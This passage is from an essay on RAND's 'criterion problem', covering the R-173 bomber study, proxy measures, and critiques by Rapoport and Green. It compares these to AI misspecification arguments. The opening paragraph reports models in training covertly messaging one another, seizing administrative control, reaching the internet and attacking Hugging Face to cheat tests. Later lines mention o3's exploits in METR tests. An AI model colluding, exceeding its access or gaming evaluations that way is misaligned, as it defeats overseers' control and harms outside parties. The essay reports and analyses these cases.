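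An incident at OpenAI in 2026 tested the premise outside an evaluation. Rogero recounts that models in training exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI revoked their access, patched the weaknesses and continued the training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon after, they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set. The damage was far from catastrophic, but OpenAI had discovered the original intrusion only because it crashed a system.

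## Choosing the wrong measure: RAND's criterion problem

In January 1951 six RAND economists wrote *What Is the Best System?*, a paper on how to tell whether one weapon is better than another. They argued that some plausible tests were logically incorrect and would identify the better weapon only by accident. Their colleagues had supplied a good example ten months earlier with the Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis, known as R-173, an attempt to choose the Air Force's next nuclear bomber by calculation.

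### The bombers the Air Force refused

In *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, Watts (2017) traces the study to the mathematician Warren Weaver, who had led the government's Applied Mathematics Panel during the Second World War and hoped for a mathematical science of warfare. Weaver wanted to quantify the "military worth" of any use of force, meaning the excess of the return over the cost. Edwin Paxson, who had worked with him on the panel, had joined RAND by 1947 and set out to do this for a single atomic attack on Soviet industry. The work kept growing, and the aircraft design alone required more than a hundred equations. Paxson and his assistant also modelled duels between bombers and fighters. They calculated that a fighter in a certain position would shoot down its bomber 60 percent of the time, but the actual rate during the war had been 2 percent.

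In June 1949 Frank Collbohm, who ran RAND, used an Air Force question about the size of a new bomb to press Paxson for results. Paxson narrowed the problem to which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in an initial strike, given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed budget to buy a striking force and operate it for four years. RAND's report, finished in March 1950, covered at least 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber and used three ratios to choose among them.

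| Ratio to maximize | Bomber selected |
|---|---|
| Damage for a fixed cost, ignoring losses | Turboprop of about 107,000 pounds |
| Damage per pound of aircraft lost | Turboprop of about 107,000 pounds |
| Damage per aircrew lost | Turboprop of about 170,000 pounds |

A turboprop uses a gas turbine to turn a propeller. A turboprop bomber was cheap and had a good range, but it was slower than a jet. The aircraft in the last row is probably heavier because that ratio leaves out the weight of the aircraft lost. A big bomber and a small one each carry one crew, so extra weight counts against a design much less when the analyst counts crews lost than when he counts pounds lost.

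R-173 counted bomber crews in part of its analysis, and doing so raised the recommended bomber weight by almost 60 percent. The common story that it chose cheap bombers because its analysts ignored the crews' lives is true of the ratio that set losses aside, but not of the study as a whole. Still, the crew count can't show how much the analysts cared about the men, because each lost bomber takes one crew with it, so a count of crews is also a count of aircraft. The three ratios gave no way to choose between the two bombers, because none of them set how much money a crew was worth. They also didn't count the people who lived around the targets as losses.

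The Air Force rejected both bombers. It had already committed to jets, settling on an all-jet design for the B-52 in October 1948 and ordering 87 of the smaller B-47s a month later. In June 1950 General George Kenney, at the Air University, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff to complain about RAND's budget bombers, and his staff prepared a critique. They pointed out that the study assumed small budgets, and suggested that jets would be more efficient with larger ones. The study also assumed a single strike, so it did not count the value of a bomber returning to fly again. The staff expected a study of repeated strikes to favour the jet.

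The objection about budgets has little to do with the measure. President Truman had proposed holding defence spending to $14.3 billion for the 1950 fiscal year, and RAND's analysts planned for similar budgets. Then North Korea invaded the South, in the same month as Kenney's letter, and the Defense Department's budget for the following year passed $47 billion. A perfect measure of damage would not have helped Paxson predict that increase. The objection about returning bombers does concern the measure, because the Air Force wanted a force that could go on fighting and the ratios gave no credit for that. The Air Force rejected the result. The omission was a specification error, although the Air Force was not a neutral judge, since it had already ordered its jets.

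Watts thinks the long career of the B-52, which the Air Force still flies, does much to vindicate the refusal. This is odd evidence, since decades of service in other kinds of war are a poor guide to which bomber would have done the most damage in one atomic strike in the 1950s. But the B-52's career does suggest that the question was too narrow. Abraham Kaplan, a philosopher at RAND, had warned of this in 1948, when he wrote that nobody could define military worth without considering the total objectives of the action and the whole society in which it takes place.

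### Why a ratio misleads

RAND's economists had a more general complaint about tests like Paxson's. One of them, Roland McKean, gave the standard illustration in 1964, which Watts reproduces. It compares a bombing system already on hand, which costs $1 billion and would destroy 10 targets, with another that costs $50 billion and would destroy 200. The last two rows of the table add the value of destroying a target, which McKean left open.

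| | System on hand | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Targets destroyed | 10 | 200 |
| Cost | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Targets per billion dollars | 10 | 4 |
| Gain minus cost, if a target is worth $200 million | $1 billion | –$10 billion |
| Gain minus cost, if a target is worth $500 million | $4 billion | $50 billion |

The system on hand has the better ratio in every case. But if destroying a target is worth more than about $258 million, the larger system is worth the extra cost. McKean remarked that the cheap system might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively".

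The example works only because nobody can buy fifty copies of the cheap system. If they could, $50 billion would destroy 500 targets, and maximizing the ratio would have led to a good choice. In practice returns usually diminish, because the first bombers take the easiest targets and later ones are left with targets that are harder to reach. Suppose that a force costing C billion dollars destroys 10√C targets. The number of targets per billion dollars is then 10/√C, which is highest for the smallest possible force, so an analyst who maximizes the ratio will recommend buying almost nothing. If destroying each target is worth $1 billion, the gain minus the cost is 10√C − C billion dollars, which is greatest when the force costs $25 billion and destroys 50 targets.

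*What Is the Best System?* gives diminishing returns as one of two reasons such ratios fail. The other is that a ratio of one output to one input leaves out every other scarce resource. A planner who maximizes damage per crew lost will use money, fuel and uranium freely to save a crew, and one who maximizes damage per dollar will sacrifice crews to save money.

These criticisms apply more to some of R-173's ratios than to others. R-173 held cost fixed when it calculated damage per unit cost, so maximizing that ratio was the same as maximizing damage, and the force could not shrink to nothing. But the fixed budget could itself be the wrong size, which was another error on the economists' list. The two ratios that counted losses did not rule out very small attacks, so a force could score very well on both by attacking only a few weakly defended targets.

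The economists' preferred remedy was to subtract costs from gains, as Weaver had done when he defined military worth as an excess of return over cost. But subtraction requires a common unit. Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, and McKean wrote in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960) that there was no generally acceptable way to subtract dollars or lost aircraft from enemy targets destroyed. This probably explains much of the appeal of ratios, since an analyst can divide targets by dollars without deciding what a target is worth.

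### Stand-ins for what the client wants

The RAND economists called this difficulty the *criterion problem*. A criterion is the test an analyst uses to judge one policy better than another, and the problem is how to choose it. According to *What Is the Best System?*, the right test would be the total benefit to society minus the total harm, but nobody knew how to define or measure either. An analyst has to use some other test, and the authors thought that choosing one unavoidably required judgment.

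In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, McKean (1953) explained to analysts that people would like to maximize utility, profit or welfare but can't observe these in real problems. Instead they use a "proximate" criterion, which they hope reflects what they want. In his example, a company that delivers machine parts wants profit, but its analysts can't trace each delivery method's full effect on profit, so they look for the cheapest way to deliver within 48 hours. This criterion doesn't measure whether the parts arrive undamaged.

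He also told a joke about a motorcycle policeman chasing a speeding car. The policeman has almost caught it when his motorcycle seems to stop, so he gets off to see what is wrong. In fact the car has accelerated to 120 miles an hour, and he has stepped off a moving motorcycle. McKean explained that the policeman had judged his own speed by how fast the gap was closing.

McKean described all analysis as *incomplete optimization*, because nobody can consider every alternative, foresee every outside event or use a perfect criterion. He said it was impossible to demonstrate that incomplete optimization generally leads towards what people want, and that some analyses might do worse than flipping a coin. *Suboptimization* is a special case that arises because large organizations leave most decisions to departments, each of which chooses by its own test. A foreman who minimizes rejected parts, or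 an office that maximizes letters per typist, may look more efficient but leave the organization worse off.

A military example shows how sensible people can make this mistake. Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, described fighters that carried enough armament for a 50 percent chance of destroying a bomber they intercepted. Experienced officers thought this excellent because it was much better than anything in the Second World War. But the country now had to stop one massive atomic attack, or at most a few. Getting a fighter into position to fire cost so much that even lavish spending on armament would hardly affect the total. RAND found that heavier armament would raise the defence's power to destroy bombers by nearly half, while reducing the fighters' performance by about 5 percent. Saving weight and money on weapons made sense only if one considered a single aircraft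 rather than the defence of the country. Hitch thought that some officers had reached the same conclusion without written calculations, but the doctrine didn't change until the analysts presented their study.

Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts usually took the first plausible criterion that came to mind. If several came to mind, they tried them all and compromised among the answers. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, suspected that scientists avoided the question of criteria because it involved value judgments, which they did not consider scientific. Some let the customer choose. Others wrote down every measure they could think of and had the machines optimize for each in turn, which Hitch called "mechanitis". He named no study, but R-173, with its three ratios and two bombers, comes close to his description.

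The same comment contains the RAND economists' best example of a bad measure. Warships escorting a convoy form a screen around it to keep submarines out. Someone had proposed judging a formation by how likely it was to stop submarines from getting through. Hitch pointed out that keeping all the ships in harbour would probably minimize penetrations. If the analyst rules that out, the best answer becomes a very dense screen. But denser screens mean fewer of them, which may not get enough shipping across the Atlantic. The analyst could add a constraint against that too. Hitch concluded that analysts should be wary of criteria that need repeated constraints to prevent absurd results. This measure would keep needing them because it ignored the supplies that the screen was meant to get across the ocean.

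Qwen's developers had a similar experience with their agents on GitHub. Hitch advised replacing the measure in such cases instead of adding rules to it.

Hitch and McKean wanted analysts to cut a problem down to a manageable size and then check that the test they used for it agreed with the larger purpose. They called attempts to maximize a "social welfare function" for national security, which would have to cover everything that matters, impractical and sterile. McKean also thought that prices could sometimes keep individual choices in line with the larger purpose. He suggested that soldiers who buy their uniforms out of an allowance will look after them in a way that suits the Defense Department, but that if they had to buy rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, their choices might serve the department badly.

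RAND's economists also recognized that some disagreements came from differing values (a value dispute) rather than a badly chosen measure (a specification error). In his 1955 paper, Hitch wrote that decision-makers differ in their ultimate values. When they do, he said, the analyst can only report that one system is best for one aim and another system for another.

By the late 1950s, warnings of this kind had become part of RAND's teaching. Herman Kahn, whom Rapoport later attacked, helped write some of them. In *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, Kahn and Mann (1957) said that systems analysts sometimes lacked definite objectives and that competent, honest people often did the work badly. Their planned chapter "Ten Common Pitfalls" began as a diatribe against common practices, but they softened it in the interest of "fair play, manners, and justice". RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) stressed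 that optimization cannot be complete and that the question matters more than the model. Quade and Boucher (1968), in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, devoted a chapter to pitfalls and limitations, including the use of side issues as criteria. Outsiders who accused the strategists of measuring the wrong thing were therefore often repeating their colleagues' warnings.

This doesn't show that the teaching worked. Hitch admitted in 1955 that RAND had struggled for eight years with how to choose criteria, with moderate success at best, and had found more rules about what to avoid than about what to do.

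### A criterion that changed during the work

The economists' favourite counterexample to R-173 was Wohlstetter's study of air bases. Congress had authorized $3.5 billion for air bases for the 1952 fiscal year, including $1.5 billion for overseas bases from which the Strategic Air Command's bombers would fight. The Air Force asked RAND how to choose the sites. According to Watts, Wohlstetter, then a consultant, nearly turned the job down because it looked so mechanical.

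A narrow analyst could have answered the question of where to build overseas bases by comparing climate, terrain and building costs. Wohlstetter noticed that a base close to Soviet targets is also close to Soviet bombers. His team instead asked how to base and operate the whole force. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) organized their answer around each base's distance from four things: the targets, the best points of entry into Soviet defences, its own supplies, and the places where an enemy could launch an attack on it.

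They then compared four ways of using about 1,600 medium jet bombers. The bombers could operate from bases close to the Soviet Union, from overseas bases farther back, or from the United States, refuelling either in the air or on the ground at overseas airfields. Operating from overseas bases, near or far, left the bombers too exposed. Refuelling in the air kept them safer but cost too much. Reaching targets 5,200 nautical miles away instead of 1,750 made the system ten times as expensive. The best option was to fly from the United States and land overseas only briefly to refuel.

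Andrew Marshall, who co-wrote *What Is the Best System?*, told Watts in 2016 that the survival of the bombers had become Wohlstetter's main criterion. Marshall had earlier said that Wohlstetter's "crucial invention" was to stay open to the possibility that his first ideas about the criterion were wrong. The report by Wohlstetter and his colleagues describes a smaller change. They still looked for the system with the most striking power, as Paxson had looked for the most damage, but they calculated that power for a war in which the Soviet Union also attacks the bombers. They kept the proxy but measured it under conditions that brought it closer to the force's purpose of deterrence.

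The usual account of the study also exaggerates how much the Air Force had to change its plan. The report says that the plan at the time already contained much of the recommended system and was moving closer to it.

Even this study left something out, if Hitch was right a year later about which problems an analyst can safely isolate. He gave the choice between American and overseas bases as an example of a problem that an analyst can't. He wrote that overseas bases have political and strategic effects far beyond bomber operations, and that analysts would be stupid to ignore them when making the choice. Wohlstetter's team had discussed politics, but mainly as a limit on which sites were available, and had concluded that comparative costs and effectiveness could settle the matter. Hitch did not mention the study, and its recommendation kept many overseas airfields in use, but his position is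 still hard to reconcile with the team's.

In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1958) later described the general problem as a chain in which each objective serves a further one, so "one man's means is another man's objective". The Air Force, for example, had asked contractors to build air bases in the United States as compactly as fire safety allowed, to save on roads and plumbing. The contractors treated compactness as the goal. But a compact base is presumably easier to destroy with one bomb, so someone higher up the chain has to reconsider that goal.

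Wohlstetter also showed how quickly objectives can change. The Air Force conceived the B-36 bomber in April 1941 as a hedge against the loss of Britain. By 1943 it was a hedge against failure in the Pacific, and later against trouble with the B-29. After the war it became a way to reach the Soviet Union if the United States could not obtain bases abroad. An analyst who had optimized the aircraft for its first purpose would have chosen an objective that soon became outdated.

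### How much of the AI argument RAND's economists had

These papers state the first of the five premises almost exactly. McKean's proximate criterion is a proxy, and the economists explained why nobody could close the gap between it and a complete objective by taking more care. In Watts's paraphrase of the 1951 paper, they "neither possess nor know how to derive" such an objective.

The economists also came close to the premise about stronger optimization. *What Is the Best System?* warned that criteria such as damage per pound, if "applied with vigor over the widest possible range" of designs, would probably lead to widely different systems. An analyst choosing between two similar bombers can't go far wrong whichever ratio he uses, but one who searches 400,000 combinations may end up with an extreme design. The economists' reason, that maximizing output for one input wastes the others, also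 resembles the reasoning in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes. But the economists did not say that the harm keeps growing as the search improves, or that it might have no limit.

Hitch's plan to keep ships in harbour illustrates the premise about unforeseen means, because it satisfies the measure perfectly and nobody would have thought to forbid it. But Hitch invented the plan to show that the measure was bad, and no navy would have adopted it. In METR's tests, by contrast, o3 carried out its exploits before anyone had read them.

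The RAND papers differ from the AI argument on its second premise, which concerns an optimizer that pursues its objective as stated. RAND's optimizer was an analyst who used a computer and produced a report. He could notice that the answer was silly, and his client could reject it, as the Air Force rejected the turboprops. Mechanitis, in which the analyst stops thinking and lets the computer run, comes closest to a machine that pursues the stated objective. Even then, the computer produces only numbers, and a person decides what to do with them. Hitch did not think of machines as formidable optimizers. He observed in 1955 that none could yet match a good chess player, and that people were much better at picking out the variables that matter.

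The client's power to refuse a recommendation protects people only when the client dislikes the result. A client may like a bad measure, so the targeting plans that the armed forces adopted are a harder test of this safeguard than a bomber the Air Force never wanted.

RAND's economists worried about errors that come to light too late. Watts contrasts their work with that of analysts in the Second World War, who decided such matters as whether to paint bombers black or white and soon learned from operations whether they had been right. RAND's advice concerned forces that the Air Force would have to live with for ten or fifteen years, with no war to test them, so a country could discover that it had bought the wrong bombers only by losing a war. This resembles the fifth premise, but the cause is different. Correction came late at RAND because wars are rare and weapons take years to build, whereas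 in the AI argument it may come late because the system itself outpaces or obstructs the people correcting it. None of these papers describes a criterion that prevented people from revising it. Wohlstetter's team revised theirs and no one stopped them, which is close to the regular revision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

RAND's economists therefore anticipated part of the AI argument in the strict sense that they made the same claim about incomplete objectives and gave a similar reason why optimizing for them goes wrong. They did not anticipate an optimizer that acts on its own.

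### The same idea in other institutions

Researchers outside RAND also saw that measures go wrong. In 1956 V. F. Ridgway, who studied management, collected cases from offices and factories in *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*. One employment agency judged its staff by the number of interviews they held, so they held many interviews and paid less attention to finding people jobs. Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) described universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. Goodhart's remark about statistical regularities, made the same year, came from his work on monetary policy. In 1979 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it. School test scores were one of his examples.

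In most of these cases, unlike in R-173, the people being measured responded to the measure. The interviewers knew how the agency judged them and changed their behaviour to suit. The bombers in Paxson's calculation had fixed properties, and the trouble came from an analyst who searched among them with a poor test. The AI argument combines the two problems. Training searches among possible behaviours for those that score well, as Paxson searched among bombers, and can produce a system that exploits its scoring, as the interviewers did. Ridgway and Kerr are therefore closer than the RAND economists to cases like o3's, in which the system being scored games the score. The economists better describe how a search affects everything its criterion leaves out.

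Organizations can also use narrow measures for reasons unrelated to search. In *Ways To Go Wrong*, Kahn and Wiener put narrow criteria first in a list of ten pitfalls, and blamed decision-makers who are parochial, partisan, self-interested or not yet used to newly relevant criteria. The Air Force's response to R-173 is an example of self-interest. It rejected the report's bombers but, according to Watts, quickly adopted its method, because many airmen saw that the method's apparent scientific rigour would help them compete with the Navy for money.

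RAND raised the problem a few years before Ridgway, but that is weak evidence that RAND thought of it first. McKean told his audience in 1953 that his argument was "by no means original". He cited philosophers and theologians who warned against pursuing the wrong ends efficiently, and the economist Frank Knight, who taught that efficiency means nothing until someone has said what counts as useful. He also credited Hitch with comparing the problem to an older topic in economics, the gap between what an action costs a firm and what it costs everyone. For example, a factory that burns soft coal pays for the coal, while its neighbours pay for extra laundry and perhaps for doctors.

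If people keep arriving at the idea wherever they manage things by numbers, its appearance at RAND is weak evidence of where AI researchers got it. It would be hard to show RAND's influence under Skinner's conditions, since later authors could have found the idea in at least four other places. Writers on AI also speak of Goodhart's law rather than the criterion problem, which suggests a source other than RAND.

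## Values left out and values in dispute

RAND's economists assumed their client's purpose was sound and looked for a criterion that served it better. Two academics attacked the strategists on other grounds. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategic thinking excludes conscience. Philip Green, a political scientist, argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that the strategists' claims to technical rationality concealed political and moral choices. A better criterion would have resolved some of Rapoport and Green's complaints, but not the ones they cared about most.

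### Rapoport's case against strategic thinking

*Explaining the Long Peace* calls Rapoport one of the most prominent game theorists of his time, and lists Morgenstern, the theory's co-founder, among those who objected to how strategists were using it. Kopelman recounts in *Tit for Tat and Beyond* that Rapoport was born in Russia and spent part of the Second World War in an Alaskan control tower, giving instructions in Russian to Soviet pilots who had come to collect American planes.

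His argument has roughly five steps:

1. To calculate the best move in a conflict, a strategist must put a number on every outcome for each side, including mass death.
2. The calculation assumes that each side wants only the highest number for itself.
3. The United States and the Soviet Union are not in a conflict of that kind, because both gain from peace, and choices that are rational for each can ruin both.
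4. A strategist can keep calculating only by putting out of mind the people the numbers stand for.
5. Conscience requires keeping those people in mind, so nobody can think strategically and conscientiously at the same time.

The psychologist D. W. Harding, who reviewed Rapoport's books for The New York Review of Books in 1970, thought rough numbers were possible but worried that people would forget how rough they were once they saw exact figures, and RAND's economists would have agreed.

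The *prisoner's dilemma*, a game that Rapoport studied for years, illustrates the third step. Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. Simpson (2018), in *Game Theory and Peace Research*, gives the sentences that Rapoport used in his lectures:

| Your sentence | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | 1 year | 10 years |
| You confess | 3 months | 5 years |

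A prisoner who confesses gets a shorter sentence whatever the other does. If both confess for this reason, each serves five years, although each would have served one if both had kept quiet. Rapoport thought this paradox should make people reconsider what they mean by a rational decision.

According to Harding's review, Rapoport also accused the strategists of treating the Cold War as a *zero-sum* game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. This was unfair to many of them. Green, also a critic of the strategists, wrote in the same year that they all agreed war was not zero-sum, and Rapoport noted in his own book that in nearly all their recent writings they said nobody could win a nuclear war. The prisoner's dilemma is a better argument for Rapoport, because it is not zero-sum and self-interested reasoning still leads both players to a result they would rather avoid.

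The fourth and fifth steps are central to the book. In a passage that Kopelman quotes, Rapoport wrote, "One cannot play chess if one becomes aware of the pieces as living souls." He added that the white and black pieces have more in common with each other than with the players, and that anyone who sees this loses interest in who wins.

This is partly a claim about psychology, and the evidence is mixed. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that RAND's early strategists almost never used moral language in their work. But many of them had fled or lived through the Second World War, and they made moral judgments when they played out political crises in games. Their silence about ethics doesn't prove that they had forgotten the people involved. A surgeon also stops thinking about the patient's fear while cutting, but that doesn't mean the surgeon lacks a conscience. Rapoport could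 reply that the surgeon is cutting for the patient's benefit, while the strategist plans to kill the people he has stopped thinking about. This is a good reply, but it shifts the objection from how strategists think to what they are prepared to do.

Rapoport also worried that people who are taught that it is rational to look after only themselves might start to do so. According to Simpson, he thought that assumptions about human behaviour can change that behaviour, whereas assumptions in the natural sciences usually leave the thing under study unchanged.

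### Green's case against the experts

Green's main concern in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (January 1964) was the strategists' authority. He held that a choice among strategies, including disarmament, depends partly on what sort of world one hopes to see. Yet the strategists, he said, presented deterrence as the finding of an academic discipline, which made opponents of deterrence look biased or ignorant. Green argued that the discipline could not support any such finding. He concluded that the recommendation must have come from the strategists' existing political commitments, which the public was mistaking for expertise.

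Green wrote most about the third premise. Game theory requires numerical values for outcomes, and he saw no practical way to assign them to the goods at stake in national survival. Even with such numbers, a game that isn't zero-sum often has several reasonable solutions, and the players must bargain over which one to adopt.

Schelling had tried to avoid this problem with experiments. In one, two people separately divided $100 into two piles, and kept their shares only if their divisions matched. Most chose an even split. Schelling inferred that adversaries could also settle without talking on an obvious limit, such as not using nuclear weapons at all. Green objected that the players came from one culture, had no real quarrel, and played for tiny or imaginary stakes. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch induced something closer to real hostility in similar experiments, he tentatively reached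 the opposite conclusions.

Green was harsher about Kahn, whose calculations about civil defence he considered largely invented. He pointed out that Kahn's various estimates of the deaths from a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million. Kahn had also admitted that his study covered radioactivity, physical destruction and casualties separately, and that he had doubts about whether the country could cope with all of them at once.

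In Green's view, the more mathematical writers had shown only that trying to deter is rational for a nation with no values besides those associated with deterrence. This is close to a truism, and it does not show how much Americans valued other things.

Green's last inference is weaker than the rest. Even if a method can't support a conclusion, it doesn't follow that political values produced it. False beliefs could also have produced it, and Green mentions the missile gap, the imaginary Soviet lead that misled Ellsberg and his colleagues. His second premise also fits some strategists better than others. He wanted strategists to act as technicians who explain what follows from different views of the world, and Hitch had recommended nearly the same thing in 1955.

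### What the strategists replied

Albert Wohlstetter argued that his critics had misunderstood his work. The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett had blamed game theory for dire effects on policy, and Wohlstetter later recalled in The New York Review of Books that he had answered him in an essay called "Sin and Games in America". In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1968) wrote that "contrary to current legend" studies like his had made little or no use of game theory. They depended on laborious research into aircraft, costs and operations, and he guessed that academic journals about conflict used far more game theory than RAND's advisers did. He also denied that such studies concerned only means. He understood strategy to include a choice of ends, and governments have many ends that conflict only in part.

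This argument works well against critics who blame the equations, but less well against Green, who attacked systems analysis as well as game theory and complained that the strategists did not seriously consider some ends. Wohlstetter's examples of large choices include arms control and treaties between adversaries, but in all of them the two sides stay armed. Green wanted strategists to consider general disarmament, and even surrender as a way to survive.

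Schelling reviewed Rapoport's *Strategy and Conscience* in 1964. In *Can Game Theory Combat Discrimination?*, Amadae quotes Schelling's objection that Rapoport "wants to redefine rationality" so that cooperating counts as rational even when each person has an incentive not to cooperate. Calling cooperation rational does not change the other player's incentives, and Schelling thought it foolish to rely on an opponent's conscience.

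Rapoport's own experiments give Schelling some support. According to Harding's review, students played the prisoner's dilemma for money 300 times in a row, and more than half of the pairs of men had settled into cooperation by the end. But when one player kept cooperating while the other kept defecting, the cooperator's attempt to convert the defector failed about two and a half times as often as it succeeded. Nuclear adversaries also might not get a second round in which to learn.

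Amadae thinks Schelling missed the main point. Rapoport feared that game theory taught diplomats that kindness is irrational, which is different from warning them not to count on an opponent's kindness. Schelling's reply covers what to expect from an opponent but not how the training affects the strategist.

### A method that serves any end

The mathematician Morton Davis made a more general defence in 1970, in an exchange with Harding. He compared the game theorist to the Cheshire Cat, who would not tell Alice which road to take until he knew where she wanted to go. The theory takes the players' attitudes as given, whether they are hostile, compassionate or a mixture.

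The prisoners show that he was right about the mathematics. Suppose each prisoner counts a year of his partner's sentence as one-tenth as bad as a year of his own, and wants the lowest total:

| Own years + 0.1 × partner's years | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | 1.10 | 10.03 |
| You confess | 1.25 | 5.50 |

Confessing is no longer best in every case. A very small amount of concern for his partner is enough to make silence the better choice for a prisoner who expects silence. But one who expects a confession should still confess, and he would have to care slightly more about his partner than about himself for silence to be best whatever his partner does. So game theory can account for conscience, but each player still faces Schelling's question of what the other will do.

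In practice strategists tended to assume selfishness. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, argues that game theory supported an unprovoked attack only with the added assumption that each side cared about nobody but itself. Von Neumann saw the nuclear confrontation as a prisoner's dilemma between such self-regarding players, and concluded that the United States should attack at once. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered a preventive war, but neither would approve an unprovoked attack.

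Harding replied to Davis that a theory's focus can conceal moral assumptions. He suspected that game theory had to neglect conflicts in which the players learn from each other and change what they want, as happens in most honest, lasting marriages.

Arguments about AI use a thesis much like Davis's. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He called this the *orthogonality thesis* because intelligence and goals can vary independently. A highly intelligent system might have the goal of curing diseases or of counting grains of sand, and more intelligence would only make it better at achieving that goal.

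Both claims separate skill in choosing means from the choice of ends. Davis's is more modest because it describes mathematics that people may or may not apply, while Bostrom's concerns what kinds of mind are possible. Davis used the separation to defend the theory, arguing that if somebody applies it to a cruel end, the cruelty comes from that person. Writers on AI instead use the separation to warn that making a system smarter will not make it kind.

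Rapoport took the other side. In an autobiographical sketch that Kopelman quotes, he criticized the view that a scientist only shows how to reach given goals, without asking who gave them and why. He also thought that a rationality which ignored human feeling about mass killing was fatally flawed. If full rationality included conscience, a fully rational machine would have one too, and much of the worry about AI would disappear. Rapoport was probably making a point about what deserves to be called rational. That point is compatible with Bostrom's thesis if "intelligence" means only skill at reaching goals. But on this question the AI argument is much closer to the strategists' defence than to Rapoport's criticism.

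### The test

Asking the town council whether a result was what it meant was enough for the ambulance. The strategists' cases need a stricter question: would the principal, fully informed, reject the outcome? Suppose an analyst is told to maximize M and recommends option x. Let U stand for everything the principal wants. The analyst has made a specification error if some other available option y would have given the principal more of what he wants:

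U(y) > U(x)

If x really is best by one person's values U, but another person with values V prefers y, they have a value dispute. A badly stated objective may also serve a bad purpose, so the same case can involve both left-out values and a value dispute.

A fully informed principal will also reject an outcome that came from a factual mistake, such as a wrong count of Soviet missiles. To exclude such cases, one has to ask whether the analyst would have recommended x even with the right facts. "Fully informed" should also mean informed about consequences and alternatives, not morally persuaded. If a pacifist converts a general, the general will reject his old war plan, even though it matched what he wanted when he approved it. The distinction is not always sharp, since photographs of a burned city may both inform a person and change what he values.

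The answer also depends on who the principal is, since an air force, a president and a voter may judge the same plan differently.

### Kahn's table

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn published a table of what he called "tragic but distinguishable postwar states". The table paired numbers of American dead with the years the economy would need to recover, and underneath it he asked whether the survivors would envy the dead.

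| Dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Many readers found Kahn's table obscene, but hardly any principal would reject its ranking, because nearly everyone prefers 20 million dead to 40 million. People who object to comparing such outcomes at all disagree with Kahn about values, so a more accurate table would not satisfy them. They may think that comparing the outcomes makes nuclear war easier to contemplate, or that a decent government should not prepare for any of them. Kahn's position is also a moral one, since refusing to compare the outcomes does nothing to save the additional 20 million people who would die in the worse one.

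Green made a different kind of complaint, that the underlying study left out how the effects of an attack interact. This is a factual objection, and Kahn could have corrected the second column with better research.

A government would make a specification error if it used the table as its objective and tried to move up a row, because the rows describe the outcome of a war but not its likelihood. Suppose that a country without shelters faces a 1 percent chance of a war that would kill 80 million people, an expected loss of 800,000 lives. Shelters would halve the deaths in a war, but they would also make leaders bolder and raise the chance of war to 3 percent, so the expected loss would rise to 1.2 million. The country would have moved up a row but become more dangerous to live in, a result its citizens would reject once they saw the calculation. Kahn would have disputed the 3 percent, because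 he believed that such preparations made threats more credible and war less likely. Evidence could in principle settle that disagreement, since it is about probabilities.

### Deaths that count for nothing

A national objective may also leave out the deaths of foreigners. Suppose a government wants to minimize A + wF, where A is the number of its own citizens killed, F is the number of foreigners killed, and w is the weight it gives to a foreign life. If an additional strike would save 1,000 citizens and kill a million foreigners, the analyst will recommend it when w is zero but advise against it when w is above one-thousandth.

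A president who sees this result might be appalled and say that he had never thought to mention foreigners. That would be a specification error of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, in which optimization uses up whatever the objective omits. Another president might answer that his duty is to his own citizens and that the analyst understood him perfectly. Anyone who objects to that answer disagrees with him about values. Because the formula is the same in both cases, pointing to the zero does not show which kind of failure it is.

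Sometimes planners went further and counted foreign deaths as a gain. Ward Wilson quotes the historian David Alan Rosenberg's finding that planners chose the aim points in the Strategic Air Command's first operations plan, in 1948, with the main purpose of "the annihilation of population", and that hitting industry was incidental. These planners did not overlook the deaths but wanted them, so the moral objection to their plan is purely a dispute over values. Whether it is also a value dispute with the president or the public depends on whether they wanted the same thing.

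The people who would die in the attack, Rapoport's chess pieces, were not the principals of anyone in Washington. The test depends only on the judgment of the person who set the objective, so an outcome can pass it and still be monstrous to everyone else affected.

### A threat that nobody wants to carry out

The test is harder to apply to a threat of retaliation, because the principal wants to make the threat but does not want to carry it out. Rapoport explained this to students with Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In Simpson's version, each driver scores 1 if both swerve. If only one swerves, he loses 10 and the other gains 10. If neither swerves, both lose 100.

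Each driver wants the other to believe that he will never swerve. But a crash is ten times as bad for him as losing face, so his opponent has reason to doubt him. Rapoport attributed to Kahn the advice to tear off the steering wheel and throw it away in full view. The other driver then has to choose between losing 10 and losing 100, and should swerve. If both drivers do this, they both die. The scores in the table count only the drivers' losses, but Rapoport added that in the global version of the game, practically everyone else's life is at stake as well as those of the "two imbeciles".

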